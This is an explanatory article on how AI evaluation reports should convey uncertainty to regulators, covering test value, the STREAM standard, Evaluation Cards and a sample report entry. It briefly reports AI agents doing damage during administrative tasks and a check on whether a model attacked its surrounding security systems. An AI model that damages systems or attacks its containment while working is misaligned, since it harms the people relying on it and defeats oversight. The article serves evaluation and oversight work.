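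The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but a weaker argument that AI is dangerous. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was denying it. For some of the disputed AI risks, comparable evidence doesn't exist yet. The warnings in the precedents also all turned out to be right, so these cases can't show how often early warnings are wrong.

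The paper distinguishes two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and "process" regulation governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information and cost much less.

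In the formula, a process rule has a small K and therefore a low cut-off. But Casper and colleagues mostly assert that K is small. They point out that leading developers have already promised to take some of the more burdensome measures on their list, such as risk assessments, but this is weak evidence about the cost to a smaller company. Critics also fear that information gathered under light rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

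The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by seventeen researchers for vague proposals and undisclosed industry ties, but the article asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Prominent supporters of evidence-based policy also acknowledge the tobacco history, and want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. Some suggest agreeing in advance what to do if particular evidence appears. A sceptic who expects no model to show dangerous capabilities in a test gives up little by agreeing to restrict any model that does.

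A real disagreement remains about burdensome restrictions on models that might be dangerous. Better information would help here too, but only if it arrives before the decision and could change it.

### What another test is worth

The regulator with the imprecise score of 40 puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 11%. If she has to decide now, she restricts the model, with an expected loss of about 0.89K. Suppose she can first run the test from the earlier example, which raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 8% of safe ones. Assume its errors are unrelated to those of the first test. An alarm would raise her probability to 54%, and she would restrict the model. No alarm would lower it to 2.5%, and she would leave the model unrestricted.

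She would still make mistakes. About 7% of the time she would restrict a safe model, and about 2% of the time she would miss a dangerous one. Her expected loss is therefore

0.07 × K + 0.02 × 9K ≈ 0.26K

if we keep the unrounded figures. The test saves her about 0.63K, so it is worth running if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay.

The same test is worthless to someone whose decision it cannot change. Suppose the cut-off for restricting a model is a 10% risk. An official who starts at 50% would still be at 18% after a reassuring result, so she would restrict the model anyway. One who starts at 1% would reach only 9% after an alarming result, so he would not restrict it. The test can affect the decisions only of people who start between about 1% and 34%. Before paying for an evaluation, a government can ask the people who will use it what they would do after each possible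 result. If they would do the same thing regardless, it should buy a more decisive test or none.

She also has to decide whether to restrict the model during the test. The need for more evidence was used as a reason to keep cigarettes on sale while researchers studied them, but it is also the reason new medicines stay off the market until their trials are finished. If restricting a safe model for a year causes a loss of K, restricting it for a month-long test causes a loss of about 0.08K, far less than the test is worth. Leaving the model available could also cause only a small loss if any harm builds up slowly and stops when she restricts it. The loss could be very large if one month is enough for a serious attack, or if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall every copy.

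Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It usually favours the step that is easier to reverse, which is often a temporary restriction. But a month's delay may be trivial for a chatbot and serious for hospitals that need a security fix. A long test may also be out of date when it ends if the developer has built a stronger model in the meantime.

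## What AI evaluation reports disclose, and how to report a range to a regulator

A regulator can compare a model's danger with a cut-off only if the evaluation report gives enough information to estimate a probability. Many published results don't. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of whether hiring software treats different groups of people fairly. Of 28 reported results, 21 were point estimates with no measure of variability. Four included a measure of variability for every figure, either confidence intervals or standard deviations or standard errors accompanied by charts of the full distribution. The other three included one for only some of their figures.

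The studies in that review date from about 2018 to 2022, and none of them tested for dangerous capabilities, so the 75% is not an estimate for today's system cards. But employers, job seekers and government regulators all have reasons to read research on hiring, and most of it still left out the range.

Wilson and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which a language model ranked equally qualified CVs under different names. They compared how often Black and white men reached the model's top 50. A common American rule of thumb treats selection as discriminatory if one group's rate is below 80% of the other's. By that rule, discrimination occurred in 55% of cases. Under another common threshold, about 67%, it occurred in 21%. Changing the threshold moved the result by about 35 points, while the sampling interval around each figure was less than 3 points wide.

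Missing details can make a result impossible to check. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims about language models compressed to make them cheaper to run. It could not assess five, four of which lacked a sample size, a baseline or any usable numbers. Two of those four are among the most cited results in the field.

The number of runs matters most when nothing went wrong in the reported runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) had AI agents repeat administrative tasks and counted how often they did damage. One model did damage in 4 of 16 attempts at a change request, which gives a 95% interval of 7% to 52% for its damage rate. An auditor who ran that task once would have missed the problem about three times in four. On several other tasks, the same model did no damage in eight attempts at each, but the 95% interval still extends to 37%.

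### Three accounts of dangerous capabilities from 2026

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a fuller account. It includes an interval for the time horizon under the usual rule for scoring cheating, and results under the other two rules, so readers can see how much the choice of rule matters. METR based its overall judgement of the model mostly on other evidence, so the interval does not show how sure it was of that judgement.

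AISI's April report on Mythos Preview gives the number of completions and attempts, so a reader can calculate an interval. It also discloses that the network had no active defenders and that performance was still rising at the token limit, but a regulator can't tell how much better an attacker with a larger token budget would do.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra are harder to use. In its August statement, the company gave no probability for the Critical level. In September, it presented stronger evidence and admitted that Astra might have seen some test material in training. It also reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, but readers need to know the number of tests to interpret that result.

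All three organisations admitted doubts about their results. But an organisation can admit doubt without revealing whether its own staff disagreed, and knowing about any disagreement would help a regulator judge how close the decision was.

### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for better reports, and it draws on advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers.

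| Group | Criteria | What the report has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test is about, which scores would count for or against it, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, who wrote the answers, and how people or a model graded the responses |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they drew out its abilities |
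| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, what the developer expects next, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreement |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one evaluation. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version. McCaslin and colleagues think a report allows proper outside scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

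STREAM's minimum for reporting uncertainty is a confidence interval or a standard error, and full credit also requires the number of runs. These requirements are fairly weak because STREAM does not specify which sources of uncertainty the interval has to cover.

STREAM's own sample answer illustrates the gap. An invented model scores 47.3% over ten complete runs of a test, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. A neighbouring example gives the standard deviation of the scores as 8.2 points. Two standard errors are then

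2 × 8.2 / √10 ≈ 5.2

which gives the published interval exactly. It therefore seems to describe only how much the score varies when the same model takes the same test again. If the test had 48 questions, like the one in another of STREAM's examples, the choice of questions alone could justify an interval of up to 14 points each way. A developer could copy this answer, get full credit and still leave out the larger source of error.

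Another criterion partly makes up for this by requiring the report to give results under different test conditions, such as other tools or safeguards, or to say that the testers tried none. In STREAM's example, the invented model's score rises from 47.3% to 52.6% with better supporting software. It reaches 63.7% when the testers also raise the resource limits and keep the best of five answers. That last score is 11 points above the top of the original interval.

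STREAM also asks developers to say in advance what a score would mean. A score "rules out" a capability if it is strong evidence that the model lacks it, and "rules in" the capability if it is strong evidence that the model has it. In one example, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test rules out expert-level help in the laboratory, because even human novices get 60%. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for more testing. This gives a regulator something close to a likelihood ratio in words, so she can see that a low score on this test should change her mind more than a high one.

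A related criterion for the whole assessment requires a report to state what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered this beforehand. In the sample answer, the developer lists five warning signs, such as an increase of at least 30 percentage points in novices' success, and says any three would have raised the model's risk level. It gave the list to the British and American institutes before testing began.

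Finally, the report has to state explicitly whether there was any notable disagreement over the results. If there was, it should describe the disagreement and how the developer handled it. In STREAM's example, three of the eight people on a safety team dissented, each for a different reason, and the company kept its risk rating but agreed to retest the model sooner.

McCaslin and colleagues say that a badly flawed evaluation can meet the STREAM standard if the report reveals enough for readers to find the flaws. A high STREAM score is therefore not evidence that the test was good, let alone that the model is safe.

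### How three developers' reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the remaining seven. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion.

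Individual evaluations scored much lower than that combined total. OpenAI's account of one test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and its account of another met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google's best was 5 of 19.

Google was the only one of the three to give labelled confidence intervals for a shared virology test, but it left out human experts' scores, which the other two included. Google's chart of six tests compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

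The o3 report shows how a small change in method can hide an improvement. On a version of the virology test with one right answer per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers later ran both models on the harder version they recommend, which requires finding every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A confidence interval around 59% would not have shown that the easier version missed this difference.

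These grades are useful but limited. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, although Reed and colleagues asked the companies to comment on the grades before publication. The reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard did, and the team has the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. The team chose companies that already published a lot, so other developers probably did worse.

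### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on someone writing a careful report. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that instead collects results that are already public. The system combines what it can find about a model, a benchmark and a test run, then flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and differences between sources. It also shows who reported the result. Researchers and policy readers can view the same evidence in different ways.

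Each score comes with a path that shows exactly what it measures. For example, the path for "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" shows that 0.994 is the accuracy on an advanced part of a 500-question set. Without the path, a policy reader might assume that the score covers the whole MATH benchmark.

Ghosh and colleagues ran the system on about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Some of those details may be in documents the system did not take in, so the percentage is a better measure of what a reader can easily find than of what developers know.

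For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. These few cases may not be typical, but a regulator with one score should not assume that another team would get the same one.

STREAM covers more of what a regulator needs to know about a single dangerous-capability evaluation than an Evaluation Card does. None of the card's four flags specifically covers the width of an estimate's range or the score at which a model becomes dangerous. The cards are more useful for finding out whether anyone else has run the test, and they don't depend on the developer agreeing to fill in a form.

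### Official guidance and the law

Government institutes have begun to publish advice too. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the country's institute, says that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. Its example is a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval of 74% to 89%. It also asks evaluators to describe their methods, the model's settings and the limits of the result, and to disclose any relationship with the developer.

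*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers who refine their prompts during elicitation record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could then see whether the score had levelled off or was still rising when the testers stopped. But the document covers only automated tests, and it excludes tests of agents, red-teaming, trials with human participants and the interpretation of results. Much of the evidence on Sol, Mythos Preview and AI help for novices in the laboratory is therefore outside its scope.

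The same document describes a requirement in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. An appendix on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. A developer could hardly demonstrate reproducibility without saying how many runs it did and how much the results varied, so the requirement gives regulators good grounds to ask for both.

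California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks. The law requires large developers to publish those frameworks and report serious incidents. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of rules and cases for testing AI systems, quotes the legislature's finding that some developers' reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and that standardised and objective reporting should be mandatory.

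That passage explains why the legislature acted, but it does not require developers to publish an interval. *OmniCompliance-100K* nevertheless labels Mistral AI's sparse documentation for a 2023 model as a violation of the passage, although the law did not exist until two years later. A regulator who wants developers to report a range should cite a specific duty to do so or write one.

She would also have to say how to calculate it. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) studies a score that combines a model's accuracy, robustness and explainability, and that a company could compare with a required level. Until now, that score has been a single number. In simulations, "95%" intervals contained the true value 80.2% to 99.8% of the time when they treated the three parts as independent, and 94.1% to 97.1% of the time when they allowed for the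 connection between the parts.

If the parts are weighted equally, the correction is the same design effect that applies to related test items. For one model that Sokolov and colleagues tested on German credit data, the average correlation between parts was about 0.35. With three equally weighted parts, the variance is 1.7 times what it would be if the parts were independent, so the interval should be about 30% wider. Sokolov and colleagues suggest recording the calculation in an "uncertainty certificate" that supports the compliance decision.

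### A model entry

A report could summarise an evaluation on one page. The example below uses the invented evaluation with an estimate of 40, a standard error of 8 and a danger threshold of 50, and its other details are also invented. The last column shows whether research supports including each line or whether the choice is mainly a judgement.

| Line | What the entry says | Basis |
|---|---|---|
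| Conclusion | This test does not rule out the dangerous capability. | Judgement |
| Estimate | The model scored 40 out of 100 (95% interval 24 to 56). The danger threshold is 50. | Research |
| Size of the test | 60 tasks in 20 groups of three similar tasks, with one attempt at each. The interval allows for the similarity. | Research |
| Chance of exceeding the threshold | About 11 in 100, if every true score seemed equally likely before the test. | Judgement |
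| The same chance with stronger elicitation | About 35 in 100. After four more weeks of work on prompts and tools, the model scored 47 (95% interval 31 to 63). | Research |
| Not included in these numbers | Real targets may have defenders, which would make attacks harder. Attackers may find better tools than ours, which would make them easier. | Judgement |
| Evidence for danger | The score was still rising when we stopped improving the tools. | Judgement |
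| Evidence against danger | The model failed all six of the longest tasks. | Judgement |
| Dissent | Two of our seven testers think that the model is already above the threshold, because people who sell attack tools would work on them for much longer than four weeks. | Judgement |
| What would change the conclusion | On a new test four times as large, with the stronger tools, 44 or less would rule the capability out and 57 or more would rule it in. We gave these limits to the government's institute beforehand. | Judgement |
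| Testers | The developer's own staff ran the test. The government's institute has seen the full results. | Judgement |

Although the estimate is below the threshold, the entry does not open with a bare "below the threshold", because the interval extends above it and that verdict would be misleading. Another reason is that, in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people treated a clear verdict much the same whether or not they knew how often such verdicts were right, though this is only weak evidence about regulators.

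Printing the interval has better support. In the studies by van der Bles and Kerr and their colleagues, a numeric range reduced trust little or not at all, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced it more. The test size is there because Vivalt and Coville's participants responded somewhat better to sample sizes than to confidence intervals. These studies measured how people react to numbers, and they don't show that reporting the interval and test size would lead to better decisions about AI.

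Since people in Vivalt and Coville's experiments often made poor use of intervals, the entry also gives the chance of exceeding the threshold. The 11% comes from the earlier example. With stronger elicitation, the threshold is only 3 points, or 0.375 standard errors, above the estimate, so the chance is about 35%, assuming a bell curve. Research on frequencies supports writing "11 in 100", but nobody has tested whether officials decide better when a report includes the chance of exceeding a threshold.

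The regulator can replace the assumption about what seemed likely before the test with her own expectations. In the earlier example, one reader's expectations put the probability below 1% and another's put it at 19%. She needs both the estimate and the interval to recalculate the probability, so the entry should never give the probability alone.

Elicitation has its own line because changing the agent program moved one model's score by 29 points in the data from Bjarnason and colleagues. The two probabilities in the entry rest on different assumptions about the tools attackers can get. The 35% is the relevant figure if attackers can get tools as good as the testers' stronger ones, and the 11% is closer if almost nobody can.

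With a cut-off of 10%, the regulator would restrict the model on either figure, so she would not have to settle this question. A cut-off of 20% is right if missing a dangerous model is four times as bad as restricting a safe one. With that cut-off, her decision would depend on the answer, and she should restrict the model only if she thinks there is at least about a 38% chance that attackers will have the stronger tools.

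The line on what the numbers leave out lists each problem and the direction in which it biases the results, because most readers can do very little with "these results are subject to uncertainty". Lohn suggests listing the evidence for and against danger separately, which helps a regulator tell a well-tested model from one that nobody knows much about. The line on dissent follows STREAM and gives the reason for the dissent as well as the number of dissenters, because the two testers may know something that the other five don't, or all seven may be reacting to the same transcripts.

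The same arithmetic gives the scores that would change the conclusion. The larger test would have a standard error of 4, so a score of 44 would imply about a 7% chance that the model is above the threshold, and a score of 57 about a 96% chance. The present result with stronger tools suggests a 37% chance that the larger test gives a score of 44 or below, and a 13% chance that it gives 57 or above. The regulator would therefore be paying for about a 50% chance of settling the question.

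Wilson and colleagues propose a similar page, the AI Risk Report Card, which nobody has tested on readers either. It describes what might happen, how bad it would be, how much the results vary and how much the assessors know, and then gives an overall rating. Their example rates the CV-screening model "very high risk" because it combines moderate harm with high uncertainty. A single rating makes it hard to tell how much of the concern comes from evidence of harm and how much from ignorance.

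Their card also reports that harm occurs in 54% to 57% of cases. It notes that experts disagree about what counts as harm, but omits the 21% figure under the other threshold. Testers who have already calculated how much an assumption matters should report the number, as the model entry does for elicitation.

### Length

STREAM's template is three pages long, and a developer would have to fill in part of it again for every test, so few ministers will read the result. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many of the criteria need only a few sentences, and that a good checklist may even save staff time. That may help report writers, but it doesn't help an official who must read twelve evaluations before a meeting.

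Even the model entry has eleven lines, not many fewer than the 15-row tables that Spohn and colleagues showed to local officials, which were a lot to read carefully. A report should therefore give full entries only to the tests that its conclusion depends on, and the rest can go in an appendix. STREAM already allows something like this, since a developer can say that a test is not central to its safety assessment and skip explaining what each score would mean.

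An adviser who has to shorten the entry further could keep the conclusion, the two probabilities and the result that would change the conclusion. She should not give the score alone, because a minister who sees only "40, threshold 50" cannot tell that four more weeks of work on prompts and tools raised the score to 47.

### Sensitive details

Developers have reasons not to publish every detail of an evaluation. Attackers could reuse any listed prompts that got past a model's safeguards. A published test can end up in the next model's training data, which makes the test useless. Developers may also want to keep commercially valuable methods to themselves.

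Very little of this applies to the range. An attacker learns almost nothing from a standard error or the number of tasks. The line about stronger elicitation reveals a bit more, that better tools raise the score, but not which tools. STREAM lets developers black out parts of a sample question. They can also withhold sensitive details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada likewise suggests different versions for the public, trusted bodies and the developer.

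A developer could still abuse such an exception by calling embarrassing details dangerous. To prevent this, the outside body would need to see everything the developer withheld, and be free to say publicly if the omission changes the meaning of the result. A regulator should be suspicious if a developer says the interval itself is too sensitive to publish.

### Flattering intervals

The hardest problem is that whoever calculates an interval can make it look better without falsifying any data. Suppose the developer in the model entry ignores that its 60 tasks come in groups of three. The standard error falls from 8 points to 6.3 (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60)), the interval shrinks to 28 to 52, and the chance that the model exceeds the threshold falls from 11% to 6%. With a cut-off of 10%, that omission alone would change the decision from restricting the model to not restricting it.

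The developer could also lower the chance from 11% to 3% by raising the danger threshold from 50 to 55 after the test. It could also run the test many times and report only the variation between runs, as in STREAM's sample answer, or stop improving the tools once the score begins to rise.

A narrow interval helps a developer that has to rule a danger out. But if a regulator can act only when the whole interval is above the threshold, a developer would prefer a wide interval, and could get one by running a small test. A rule that asks only for "a confidence interval" lets a developer manipulate the width in whichever direction helps it.

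The regulator can remove many of these choices by fixing the threshold, the formula and a minimum elicitation effort before anyone sees the results. She can also ask for the result on every task, so her staff can redo the calculation. Neither step would stop a developer from choosing easy or irrelevant tasks. Rigid rules also have drawbacks, because a formula that suits multiple-choice questions may be wrong for ten attempts on a single network.

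Another safeguard is a tester who does not need the developer's permission to publish. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks before release, has published an assessment of GPT-5.5 separately from OpenAI's, and says it will keep doing so when transparency requires it. A second report gives the regulator another estimate, and any gap between the two can reveal uncertainty that neither report's interval includes.
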